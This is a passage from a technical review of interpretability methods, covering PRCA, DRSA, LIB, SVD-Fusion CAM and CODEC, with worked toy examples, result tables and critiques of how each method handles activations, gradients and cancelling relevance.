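The last step holds because u′ac′u is a single number and therefore equals its own transpose, u′ca′u. The matrix Σ = E[ac′ + ca′] is symmetric, and the u of length one that maximizes u′Σu satisfies

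Σu = λu

for the largest possible λ. The first component is therefore the top eigenvector of Σ, and its average relevance is λ/2. The top d eigenvectors span the most relevant subspace with d dimensions. As with PCA, the solution is exact and needs no starting guess.

If the context vector c equals a on every input, Σ becomes 2E[aa′] and PRCA reduces to uncentred PCA, which doesn't subtract the column means. The relevance of a direction u is then (u · a)², which can't be negative. When c differs from a, Σ can have negative eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors are directions that lower the target on average.

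### Two directions that cancel

In the two-unit example, where the output is 4 times unit 2, the context vector is (0, 4) on every input and the average activations are (5, 0.5). This gives

Σ = [[0, 20], [20, 4]]

The eigenvalues are about 22.1 and −18.1, and the top eigenvector is about (0.67, 0.74). PRCA's first component therefore gives almost as much weight to unit 1, which has no influence on the output, as to unit 2. This component's average relevance is about 11, although the average output is 2. The perpendicular direction, (0.74, −0.67), has an average relevance of about −9, so the two sum to 2.

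Unit 1 contributes because relevance is the product of two projections, one of the activation and one of the gradient. A direction tilted between the two units picks up a large activation from unit 1 and a large gradient from unit 2, and their product counts as relevance even though they belong to different units. Along the perpendicular direction, the two projections have opposite signs on average, so the spurious relevance cancels when the two directions are summed.

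When the context vector is the same on every input, the activations affect Σ only through their mean, m. The first component then lies exactly halfway between the directions of m and c, and its average relevance is

½(‖m‖‖c‖ + m · c)

In this example, m points almost entirely along unit 1. If unit 1 alternated between −5 and 5 instead of 0 and 10, it would have the same variance but a mean of zero. Σ would then be [[0, 0], [0, 4]], and the first component would be unit 2 alone, with a relevance of 2. PRCA's first component therefore includes unit 1 in the original example because of that unit's mean, whereas ordinary PCA picks unit 1 for its variance.

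Subtracting the mean from both units does not help here. The average of (a − m)c′ is zero whenever c is constant, so no direction has any average relevance. LRP helps somewhat because it sets unit 2's entry in c to zero on inputs where unit 2 is inactive, but the two directions still have relevances of about 6 and −4.

Keeping only the first component would give outputs of about 20, 22, 0 and 2 on the four inputs, instead of 0, 4, 0 and 4. Ablating the component would not reveal this error. On input A, removing it from the activations sets unit 2 to about −5, a value the unit never takes, and the output drops by 20, which matches the component's relevance. PRCA has the same problem in the duck example, where the score depends only on the third unit. Its first component, about (0.48, 0.48, 0.73), includes both backgrounds as well as the duck unit.

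Unlike PCA on the attribution table, PRCA gives the same result whichever axes are used, but this is only an advantage if the result is correct.

### How much cancels in real networks

Chormai and colleagues measured the relevance of single directions in image classifiers, including VGG16 and a newer design called NFNet-F0. They found a separate direction for each class and checked it on images that had not contributed to it. The table shows average relevance, with the fourth row obtained by subtracting the second from the first:

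| Part of the layer | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 11.47 | 17.22 | 6.57 | 1.19 |
| First PRCA direction | 13.63 | 44.69 | 11.29 | 1.39 |
| First PCA direction | 1.81 | 21.81 | −2.22 | 1.04 |
| All directions except PRCA's first | −2.16 | −27.47 | −4.72 | −0.20 |

In all four cases, one direction has more relevance than the whole layer, so the rest of the layer has negative relevance on average. This cancellation is modest with LRP on VGG16 but very large with Shapley values. On NFNet-F0, the leading PCA direction has negative relevance, so the strongest pattern in the activations counts as evidence against the class.

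Chormai and colleagues attribute the negative remainder to inhibitory signals, which PRCA leaves out. But in the two-unit example, the remainder is −9 even though unit 1 inhibits nothing. The VGG16 activations are taken after a ReLU, so every channel has a mean of zero or more, and channels with large means could be mixed into the first component in the same way. These totals are consistent with either explanation.

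### Splitting a prediction with DRSA

PRCA looks for the most relevant directions overall, but several visual patterns may support the same class. For the class "basketball", VGG16 seems to use the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. DRSA is designed to separate these patterns by dividing the whole activation space into K perpendicular subspaces. If a 512-channel VGG16 layer is divided into four subspaces, each has 128 dimensions, so a DRSA "concept" is a subspace rather than a single direction.

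Let Rₖₙ be the relevance of subspace k at data point n, which is one position in one image. DRSA first gives each subspace a score,

rₖ = √( (1/N) Σₙ max(0, Rₖₙ)² )

and then maximizes

( (1/K) Σₖ √rₖ )²

Squaring the relevances rewards a subspace for being highly relevant at a few data points rather than slightly relevant everywhere. Taking square roots of the scores rewards solutions in which every subspace has some relevance. For example, suppose there are two data points with a total relevance of 2 each, and two subspaces to divide it between:

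| Division of the relevance | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data point has its own subspace | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1.41 |
| Both subspaces share equally | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| One subspace has everything | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |

Unlike the PRCA problem, this one has no exact solution. The program starts from a random set of perpendicular axes, the columns of a matrix U. It then alternates between taking a small step that raises the objective and replacing U with U(U′U)^(−1/2), which makes the axes perpendicular again. Chormai and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds from each of three random starts and kept the best result. This took about ten minutes on a graphics processor for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536.

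DRSA generalizes independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals. It reduces to a version of ICA if c equals a, each subspace has one dimension, the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction, and the final step squares the scores instead of taking their square roots.

DRSA counts negative relevance as zero, so it searches for evidence in favour of a class but does not penalise cancellation. In the two-unit example, using the two units as the subspaces gives an objective of 0.7. PRCA's tilted directions, with relevances of 11 and −9, give 5.8, so DRSA would also select them.

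Both methods also require perpendicular components or subspaces. Barez and colleagues criticize this constraint in ordinary PCA because a network's features may be correlated or partly overlap. The cat and car patterns from the first example, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), are not perpendicular because they share a unit, so PRCA could not return both, however relevant they were.

### Tests that remove image patches

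To compare methods, Chormai and colleagues traced each direction's relevance back to the image, which gives a heatmap of the patches that contribute to it. They then scored the heatmaps with the same patch-removal test that they had used to compare attribution methods, where lower numbers are better. The test fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels and leaves the network itself unmodified. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they computed the directions from 10,000 activation vectors, taken at 20 positions in each of 500 photographs. The ResNet18 results cover seven types of scene from another dataset. These are the scores for heatmaps based on one direction, with the whole layer for comparison:

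| Heatmap based on | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

PRCA did better than every other single direction. With LRP on VGG16 and NFNet-F0, its lead over PCA was large, and on NFNet-F0 the PCA direction was worse than a random one. The lead was much smaller with Shapley values on VGG16 and on ResNet18, where it was about the size of the error bars or smaller. With LRP on VGG16, PRCA also had the lowest scores with more than one direction.

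On VGG16 with LRP, the heatmap from one PRCA direction was better than the heatmap from the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues see this as further evidence that PRCA removes inhibitory signals that hide weakly relevant parts of the image. However, PRCA beat the whole layer in only two of their six combinations of network and attribution method. The other combination used a different version of VGG16, also with LRP, and the difference there was just 0.07.

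For DRSA, they produced one heatmap for each of four subspaces. They ranked the patches separately in each heatmap and, at each step, removed the next most relevant patches from all four rankings. Heatmaps that highlight different parts of the image therefore do better than heatmaps that overlap. The main comparison is with DSA, a version that replaces c with a and so ignores the network's response:

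| Four subspaces | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| DSA (activations only) | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

A single heatmap of the whole layer scored 5.97 on VGG16 with LRP, but random subspaces reduced this to 4.07, so much of the improvement comes from having four heatmaps. DRSA, which takes the network's response into account, scored 0.39 lower than DSA. Taking the response into account made no difference on NFNet-F0, and the gap on ResNet18 was smaller than the largest error bar. DRSA also did better than subspaces based on human-labelled concepts wherever the researchers tested these. It outperformed DSA in most tests with other VGG16 layers and with 2 to 16 subspaces.

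These tests remove parts of the image, not directions from the network. A good score therefore shows that a direction's heatmap marks the pixels the prediction depends on, but not that the network uses the direction as a unit. A direction that mixed a relevant channel with an irrelevant one could still produce a good heatmap if both were active in the same place.

### Watermarks and butterflies

Many photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class carry a watermark of Chinese characters, and VGG16 has learned to use the watermark as evidence for the class. Chormai and colleagues divided this evidence into four subspaces and found that one of them clearly highlighted the watermark. They used this subspace's relevance to detect watermarks in 100 carton photographs, 42 of which had one. When each watermarked photograph was paired with each unmarked one, the watermarked photograph had the higher relevance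 in about 91 percent of pairs. The best cluster from an older method, which groups whole heatmaps by similarity, scored 84 percent on the same measure.

They next tried to stop the watermark from influencing predictions. The test included cartons and four classes that VGG16 often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the photographs without cartons lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 percent. Subtracting the watermark subspace's relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the network's last layer on photographs with added watermarks recovered slightly more, 4.8 points, but someone had to know about the watermark and create the training images.

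The subspace also contained contributions unrelated to the watermark, many of them negative, so the researchers subtracted only the amount by which the subspace's relevance exceeded its average for cartons. DRSA had isolated the watermark, though not completely, well enough for them to detect and partly correct the error.

In another demonstration, they divided a layer of NFNet-F0 into eight subspaces using photographs of six kinds of butterfly. They matched a subspace to a class if its relevance was unusually high for a substantial share of that class's photographs. Most subspaces matched a single class, but one that responded to white dots matched both monarchs and admirals, and another that responded to yellow surfaces matched ringlets and sulphurs. The researchers named these patterns by looking at a few examples and did not test whether changing the dots or colours would change the predictions.

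### Manipulated explanations

An imperceptible change to an image can make its heatmap resemble that of an unrelated image while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. To study how this happens, Chormai and colleagues manipulated 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers in this way and split the resulting VGG16 heatmaps into two parts, one from the first PRCA direction for the class and the other from all remaining directions.

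The PRCA part stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the false one. In the remaining part, the positive values closely resembled the false heatmap, while the negative values resembled portions of the original. When the two parts are added, these negative values cancel some of the original explanation, which makes the false one more prominent.

This example usefully separates quantities that cancel, but it covers only one class and one layer. The first PRCA direction was also the least affected. As the researchers included more directions, the combined heatmap came to resemble the false one. Someone checking a suspicious heatmap would therefore have to decide how many directions to trust.

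### A stabilized version for smaller networks

The negative remainder causes practical problems when researchers want to keep only the relevant part of a layer. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adapts PRCA for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". Its method, SubDistill, is for students that need to recognize only a few of the teacher's classes. It trains the student to match the teacher's activations along the most relevant directions and ignore the rest.

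They first tested the original PRCA by projecting a layer of ResNet18 onto its leading directions and having the network classify domestic cats. Accuracy rose slowly as they added directions, levelled off, and returned to normal only when they included directions with negative eigenvalues. With fewer directions, the network recognized two of the cat classes reasonably well but almost never the others. The original PRCA had favoured these two because the network identified them by the largest margins, so they contributed most to the average relevance.

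The new version makes several changes. Its target is the difference in log-probability between the teacher's top two classes, which favours directions that distinguish one class from another. It also subtracts the mean activations and adds two terms to the matrix, so that the components are now the eigenvectors of

E[ãc′ + cã′] + (2/β)E[ãã′] + 2βE[cc′]

where ã is the centred activation vector. The second term is PCA on the activations, and the third is uncentred PCA on the context vectors. A small β gives more weight to activations and a large β gives more weight to the network's response. For any β above zero, none of the eigenvalues can be negative. On the cat task, about 100 directions were enough to restore the original accuracy.

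The extra terms solve one problem but can again let a unit that doesn't affect the output rank highly. In the two-unit example, the first term vanishes after centring. The researchers recommend choosing β so that neither activations nor context vectors dominate, which here gives about 1.26. The components are then the two separate units, with eigenvalues of 40.6 for unit 2 and 39.8 for unit 1, so the unit that determines the output barely ranks ahead of the one that has no effect. Doubling β would separate the eigenvalues clearly, at 80.6 and 19.9. The local interaction basis (LIB) also combines both kinds of information, but it uses activations and gradients in separate steps instead of adding them together.

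SubDistill usually produced more accurate students than other distillation methods. For example, when a small network learned to classify trucks from a much larger one, it reached 89.1 percent accuracy, compared with 78.4 percent for the best alternatives. To find out why, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent:

| Task | SubDistill with PRCA | PCA directions | Random directions | No centring of the student's activations |
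|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 88.8 |
| Insects | 85.3 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| People | 60.9 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 47.7 |
| Wading birds | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Trucks | 89.1 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 83.6 |
| Domestic cats | 73.1 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 69.7 |

PRCA led PCA on five of the six tasks, but always by less than the largest standard error for that task. PCA led by 2 points on the sixth, domestic cats. Even random directions came within about 3 points of PRCA on every task, so most of SubDistill's 10.7-point lead on trucks must have come from other parts of the method. Centring the student's activations mattered far more than choosing relevant directions. Training also included a loss on the teacher's outputs, which could have taught the student much of what the chosen directions left out.

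## Decomposing activations and gradients in separate steps

PRCA multiplies activations by gradients before averaging over inputs, so a unit with a large mean and no influence can enter its first component. The local interaction basis (LIB) uses activations and gradients in separate steps. It first uses activations to find directions that vary, then uses gradients to find which of these affect the next layer. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues compared LIB with PCA on two kinds of toy model and two language models in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024).

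### From variance to influence

LIB starts at the last layer of interest, where it centres the activations and rotates them onto their principal components. It then works backwards through the network, with two steps at each layer.

LIB first applies PCA followed by whitening. It drops directions with almost no variance and divides each remaining direction by its standard deviation, so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

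The second step uses gradients. For each input, let J be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the gradient of the next layer's feature i with respect to whitened direction j. LIB stacks these matrices over all inputs and finds the right singular vectors of the stack, which are the eigenvectors of

M = E[J′J]

This amounts to uncentred PCA on the gradients. Each eigenvalue is the average squared gradient along its eigenvector, summed over the next layer's features. LIB drops directions whose eigenvalue is close to zero and multiplies each remaining direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so more influential features get larger values.

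In the duck example, where the score is 10 times unit 3, the grass and water units always add up to 10. The first step drops their sum because it never varies, leaving the contrast between grass and water, with a variance of 50, and the duck unit, with a variance of 0.25. Changing the contrast by one standard deviation doesn't affect the score, while changing the duck unit by one standard deviation changes the score by 10 × 0.5 = 5. LIB therefore keeps only the duck unit and scales it to 5 on images with a duck and −5 on the rest, which equals the score minus its average.

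Like NPEFF, LIB squares gradients so that they don't cancel, and it doesn't require a single target. LIB takes more computation on transformers because a direction at one token can affect the next layer at every later token. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced this computation by taking gradients of randomly signed sums over positions instead of a separate gradient for each position.

### Why whitening comes first

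Ideally, the features in a layer would be uncorrelated and have separate effects on the next layer. The eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix give uncorrelated features and those of M give features with separate effects, but the two sets usually differ. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) explains that whitening resolves this conflict by turning the covariance matrix into the identity matrix, which stays the same under any rotation. LIB's second rotation can then be chosen to suit M without making the features correlated again.

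Whitening also puts the gradients on a common scale. Suppose one unit has a gradient of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while another has a gradient of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. Typical variation changes the output by about 1 in the first unit and about 10 in the second. LIB therefore ranks the second unit higher, whereas PCA on the raw gradients would rank the first higher.

The resulting features don't depend on the original axes. They stay the same, apart from their signs, under any invertible linear transformation of the layer if the next layer's weights are adjusted to match, unless two eigenvalues are equal. For PRCA, this holds only for rotations.

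The derivation assumes that activations and gradients are independent enough to average separately, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It fails when a network uses a unit only on some inputs. For example, suppose the output is 4 × signal × gate:

| Input | Signal | Gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 |

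The signal varies only when the gate is closed, so replacing it with its mean of 1 would leave every output unchanged. Its variance comes from inputs A and B, but it has a gradient of 4 on inputs C and D. LIB combines the variance and gradient and keeps two directions that both include the signal, with singular values of about 2.8 and 1.4. Multiplying the signal's deviation from its mean by its gradient separately for each input would always give zero.

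### Looking ahead to the next layer or to the output

The original version of the method, the global interaction basis, computes M from gradients of the network's final layer. The local version uses gradients of the next layer's features instead, which takes less computation and is meant to produce few connections between adjacent layers. It still accounts for the output indirectly, because it prunes the next layer's features and scales them by their influence before it processes the current layer.

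Bushnaq and colleagues prove that if every layer is linear, each LIB feature connects to at most one feature in the next layer. They have no such proof for networks with nonlinearities. The global and local versions gave similar results on modular addition and on TinyStories-1M, a small language model trained on children's stories. In one modular addition network, the global version needed 131 connections across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version.

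### Results on toy models

To measure the connection between two features in adjacent layers, Bushnaq and colleagues computed integrated gradients from one to the other and took the root mean square over inputs. They then removed connections, weakest first, and counted how many the network needed to preserve its performance. The table compares LIB with PCA on this test:

| Network | Performance to preserve | Connections needed with LIB |
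|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 99.9% accuracy | Fewer across attention in all 5 networks, and across the MLP in 3 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy within 0.1 points | Fewer between all layers in all 5 networks |
| TinyStories-1M | Loss within 0.1 | Fewer across every attention and MLP layer |
| GPT-2 small | Loss within 0.1 | Slightly fewer across most MLP layers and some early attention layers |

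The modular addition networks were one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks tend to represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a researcher can check features against a known algorithm. Among the first 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP, Bushnaq and colleagues counted, across all five networks, 14 PCA features and 3 LIB features that seemed to have no effect on later layers. PCA also returned many irrelevant features just before the final linear layer, but they consider this trivial because running PCA after that layer would avoid it.

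LIB tended to need slightly fewer features than PCA to keep 99.9 percent accuracy, though this varied between networks. Its features were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. A single frequency explained more than 90 percent of the variance in 74 of the leading LIB features and 68 of the leading PCA features, but this difference came entirely from one network. In the other four, the totals were 61 for LIB and 63 for PCA.

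CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers had two hidden layers of 60 units and were only about 47 percent accurate, so they probably relied on simple cues such as colour and brightness. With LIB, one classifier needed 25 connections between each pair of layers, compared with roughly 3,600 possible connections between the two hidden layers.

In each layer, LIB also put most of the distinction between animals and vehicles into one direction, whereas PCA spread it over several. The LIB direction in the final layer alone separated the two groups almost as well as the whole network (AUROC 0.932 versus 0.946, where 1 is perfect), although only 54 percent of its variance matched the animal or vehicle label. When the researchers set the value along this direction to the correct group's average, the network's accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent,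 which shows that the network uses the direction to tell the groups apart. However, this correction gives the network part of the answer, so correcting other directions that carry the same distinction might also have raised its accuracy.

### Results on language models

In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections with either method while increasing the loss by no more than 0.1. LIB's advantage was small and noisy, and *The Local Interaction Basis*, Apollo Research's forum summary of the work, describes it as no improvement. A loss increase of 0.1 is fairly large, and the researchers chose that limit only to compare the two methods, not because they considered the lost performance unimportant.

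LIB's first four directions in the middle of GPT-2 small tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97 percent of their variance. PCA found very similar directions. Most of LIB's other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but the text that activated it moderately fitted neither description. The researchers also found no separate modules in the network of connections, and they judged sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than LIB's.

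The amount of data may explain some of the difference between the two language models. The researchers collected gradients over 10 million tokens for TinyStories-1M but only 512,000 for GPT-2 small, which took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU. They didn't use more because even being able to remove 90 percent of the connections instead of 80 would not have made the network understandable.

### Fewer features than dimensions

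Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so LIB can return at most 768 directions in it. If the model stores thousands of features in superposition, some of those directions must mix several features, however accurate the gradients are. Apollo Research had left out superposition because it wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and try something different from other groups.

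A commenter on the forum summary suggested that the softmax in attention was another cause. When one position already has nearly all the weight, the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter. One of the researchers replied that averaging gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results, so this was probably not the main problem.

The superposition explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers hoped to develop an overcomplete version of LIB, which would test it more directly. The independence assumption could also have contributed, since a language model uses different features in different contexts, much as the gate in the earlier example determines when the signal matters.

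### Heatmaps from activations or gradients

Methods that show which parts of an image support a class also differ in what they decompose. Eigen-CAM applies PCA to the activations of one convolutional layer and uses the strength of the first component at each position as a heatmap. The activations don't depend on which class a researcher asks about, so an image's heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are identical.

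Other methods decompose the gradients of a class score, arranged in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. PCG-CAM subtracts each channel's mean gradient and finds the leading pattern over positions. It projects the original gradients onto this pattern to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted activations. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, instead keep a separate weight for every position and channel. They approximate the gradient table G with its k largest singular components,

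G ≈ Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢ′

where uᵢ is a pattern over positions, vᵢ is a pattern over channels, and k is between 1 and 3. They multiply this approximation by the activations entry by entry, add up the channels and set negative values to zero. The activations enter only after the decomposition, so they have no influence on which gradient patterns the method keeps.

To test whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned about the classes, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the weights of a brain tumour classifier's final part with random numbers. The table gives the correlation between heatmaps before and after, where 1 means that the ranking of positions did not change. It also shows how often each heatmap's peak fell inside the tumour, or inside the object in a second dataset of ordinary photographs:

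| Method | Correlation after randomizing | Peak in tumour (%) | Peak in object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 12.2 | 55.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 19.9 | 89.0 |
| PCG-CAM | 0.24 | 24.6 | 86.3 |
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 25.4 | 91.4 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.31 | 25.8 | 91.2 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.28 | 43.3 | 94.7 |

Eigen-CAM's heatmaps could not change, because the randomized weights come after the layer it decomposes. But using gradients does not guarantee that a heatmap depends on the class. LayerCAM, another gradient method, had a correlation of 0.92.

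HiResCAM is the most useful comparison because it sums gradient times activation over channels, with no decomposition. With one layer, SVD-Fusion CAM placed its peaks about as accurately as HiResCAM. The large improvement on tumours came from adding a layer with a finer grid, 30 × 30 positions instead of 8 × 8. Adding this layer to a method with one weight per channel made the peaks slightly less accurate, so position-specific weights seem to matter. This control doesn't show whether HiResCAM would have gained as much from the second layer.

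Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also prove that their approximation has the smallest error bound of any table of rank k when predicting how small changes in the activations affect the class score. But the full gradient has no such error, so the proof is not a reason to prefer the approximation to HiResCAM. In the deepest layer they used for tumours, the first component accounts for only 30 percent of the total squared gradient, and the first five for 63 percent. The approximation makes the heatmap more concentrated by discarding much of the network's response.

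### The arbitrary sign of a component

A singular component has no natural sign, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged. If a method weights the channels by v alone and then removes negative values, a reversed v makes the heatmap highlight everything except the intended region. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that v pointed against the average gradient on all the brain scans and on 90.7 percent of the photographs. With the raw sign, heatmaps based on v peaked inside the tumour 0.9 percent of the time. Aligning v with the average gradient raised this to 22.2 percent.

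SVD-Fusion CAM avoids the arbitrary sign problem because it uses the product of u and v. Eigen-CAM doesn't correct for the sign, which may partly explain its poor accuracy in the table, apart from the effect of ignoring the class. PCG-CAM takes the absolute value of the finished heatmap, and removing this step cut its score on a segmentation test from 47.6 to 10.2. The absolute value makes the arbitrary sign harmless, but it also makes evidence against a class look the same as evidence for it.

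## Sparse dictionaries trained on attributions

LIB can return no more directions than a layer has dimensions, which may be why it helped so little on GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this limit, and researchers can train one on attributions as easily as on activations. Melander and colleagues did so with a method called CODEC (contribution decomposition). They also trained the same kind of autoencoder on the same network's activations for the same images, which makes their work the most direct recent comparison of factorizing attributions and factorizing activations.

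### How CODEC works

The method grew out of models of the retina. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) computed integrated gradients for the first hidden layer of a network model of a salamander's retina. Each moment of a film gave 10,368 attributions, one for each of 8 channels at each of 36 × 36 positions. When the whole screen flashed uniformly, a channel had the same input at every position, so they could sum each channel's attributions over positions, leaving 8 numbers. Three channels were enough to reproduce the burst of activity that follows a missing flash in a regular series. For stimuli without this symmetry, they suggested applying PCA to the activations or attributions but left this for future work.

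CODEC takes the score of the class that the network ranks highest as its target. It moves from a baseline image to the photograph in ten steps, and at each step it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the target's gradient. The attribution for unit j is

cⱼ ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂aⱼ at step k) × (aⱼ at step k − aⱼ at step k − 1)

This is conductance, the form of integrated gradients that follows a curved path through the hidden layer. CODEC then adds up each channel's attributions over all positions and keeps only the positive totals. Melander and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing a table for each layer they studied, with one row per image and one column per channel.

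The autoencoder turns each row c into strengths z and then into a reconstruction ĉ:

z = f(c), with zᵢ set to 0 wherever it is below τ

ĉ = Dz, with every entry of D at least 0

Here f is an encoder with a hidden layer, and the columns of D are the latents, which Melander and colleagues call modes. Training minimizes ‖c − Dz‖² plus a small penalty on the size of the dictionary's entries. In the main experiments, the dictionary had three times as many latents as the layer had channels, and τ was 0.9. Training took three to seven minutes per layer, far less than computing the attributions.

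A sigmoid confines the strengths to between 0 and 1, and the threshold then removes everything below 0.9. Each latent is therefore either off or has a strength between 0.9 and 1. Suppose two images have attributions of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0). An ordinary autoencoder could describe both with one latent at different strengths, but this one needs a second latent for the larger attributions. So the dictionary may contain several versions of one pattern at different sizes.

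### Sparser attributions

Melander and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index. For a row x with n entries, it is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The index is 0 if all the entries have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. In the earlier example with a crude score for "mainly a cat", the distant cat had activations of (2, 1, 0) and attributions of (2, 0, 0), which give indices of 0.53 and 1. According to *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026), the index arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity, but it has the advantage that rescaling x doesn't change it. This matters here because activations and attributions have different units.

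In every layer of ResNet-50 they examined, attributions were sparser than activations, and they became sparser with depth.

However, some of the gap comes from multiplication itself. When a row has many entries, H is close to 1 minus the ratio of the average absolute value to the root mean square. If each activation is multiplied by an independent random weight, the new ratio is the activations' ratio times the weights' ratio, which is below 1 unless the weights all have the same absolute value. For example, multiplying exponentially distributed activations by normally distributed weights raises H from about 0.29 to 0.44. Gradients unrelated to the activations would therefore also produce sparser attributions. A few channels do account for most of the attribution on each image, but to show that the network has learned to be more selective than chance, a researcher would have to compare the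 real attributions with ones computed from shuffled gradients.

### More dimensions and closer ties to classes

To measure dimensionality, Melander and colleagues averaged each channel over all the images in a class, applied PCA to the 1,000 class averages and counted the components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance. The count rose with depth for both activations and attributions, and was higher for attributions.

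The two autoencoders reconstructed their tables about equally well, with an average R² of 0.85 for attributions and 0.84 for activations. To measure how closely the latents followed the classes, Melander and colleagues correlated each latent's strength with an indicator that is 1 for images of a given class and 0 for the rest. Attribution latents had higher correlations than activation latents, particularly in the middle layers, and more of them exceeded 0.2. That threshold is fairly loose, because each class has only 50 images and a latent equally active on all 50 pandas and on 1,150 other photographs would still reach it.

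Using the top score as the target favours attributions on both of these measures. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (1.1, 0.9) on a photograph of a cat and (0.9, 1.1) on one of a dog. The cat score equals unit 1 and the dog score equals unit 2. The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a sparse dictionary might describe both with a single latent. But the attributions to the top score are (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Each photograph's gradient is that of its highest-scoring class, so the attributions exaggerate a small difference between the activations.

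Melander and colleagues point out that the autoencoder is trained without class labels. However, it receives the network's own prediction through the gradient, and ResNet-50's predictions are usually right. Using a different gradient for each class also increases the dimensionality, because classes with similar average activations can then have very different average attributions.

A follow-up from the same laboratory shows how strong this influence can be. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and computed the attributions of one first-layer hidden unit to all ten class scores, using 20 images of each digit. The unit mostly raised the same scores and lowered the same others whichever digit was in the image, and its activation determined the overall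 size of these effects. The sign and size of its contributions through later units also depended mainly on which score was being explained. One unit in a small network is limited evidence about ResNet-50, but if channels there behave similarly, letting the target change with the predicted class would be enough to make attributions follow the classes.

The higher class correlations in the middle layers are weak evidence that attribution latents describe those layers better, because the correlations may partly reflect computation in later layers that the gradient carries back. Comparing attribution latents with the attributions of single channels avoids this problem, since both used the same target. The latents correlated more strongly with classes, so the dictionary did find informative groups of channels.

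Melander and colleagues also varied the autoencoder's settings. Different random starting values gave nearly identical results, whereas other researchers have found that dictionaries trained on activations are unstable. However, this comparison used sums of all the latents that had a correlation above 0.2 with a class, and the sums could be stable even if the individual latents were not. Larger dictionaries gave more latents for each class, but the sums were no more closely related to the class, which suggests that the extra latents were redundant. Reconstruction was worse with a threshold of 0.9, the value in the main experiments, than with 0.5.

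### Removing and keeping channels

Correlation with a class doesn't show that a latent affects the output, so Melander and colleagues also altered the network. For each class, they found the latent most correlated with it and ranked the channels by their weight in that latent. They then either removed the highest-ranked channels or kept only those, and compared the network's accuracy on that class with its accuracy on a randomly chosen class.

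For the class "black widow", removing the 2 percent of channels chosen using the two most correlated latents sharply reduced accuracy on black widows and hardly changed accuracy on other classes. The blocks of ResNet-50 have between 256 and 2,048 channels, so 2 percent is about 5 to 41 channels. Across classes, eliminating the target class required removing fewer channels when they were ranked using attribution latents than when they were ranked using activation latents. The effect and its specificity generally increased with depth, with a sudden improvement between the sixth and seventh blocks.

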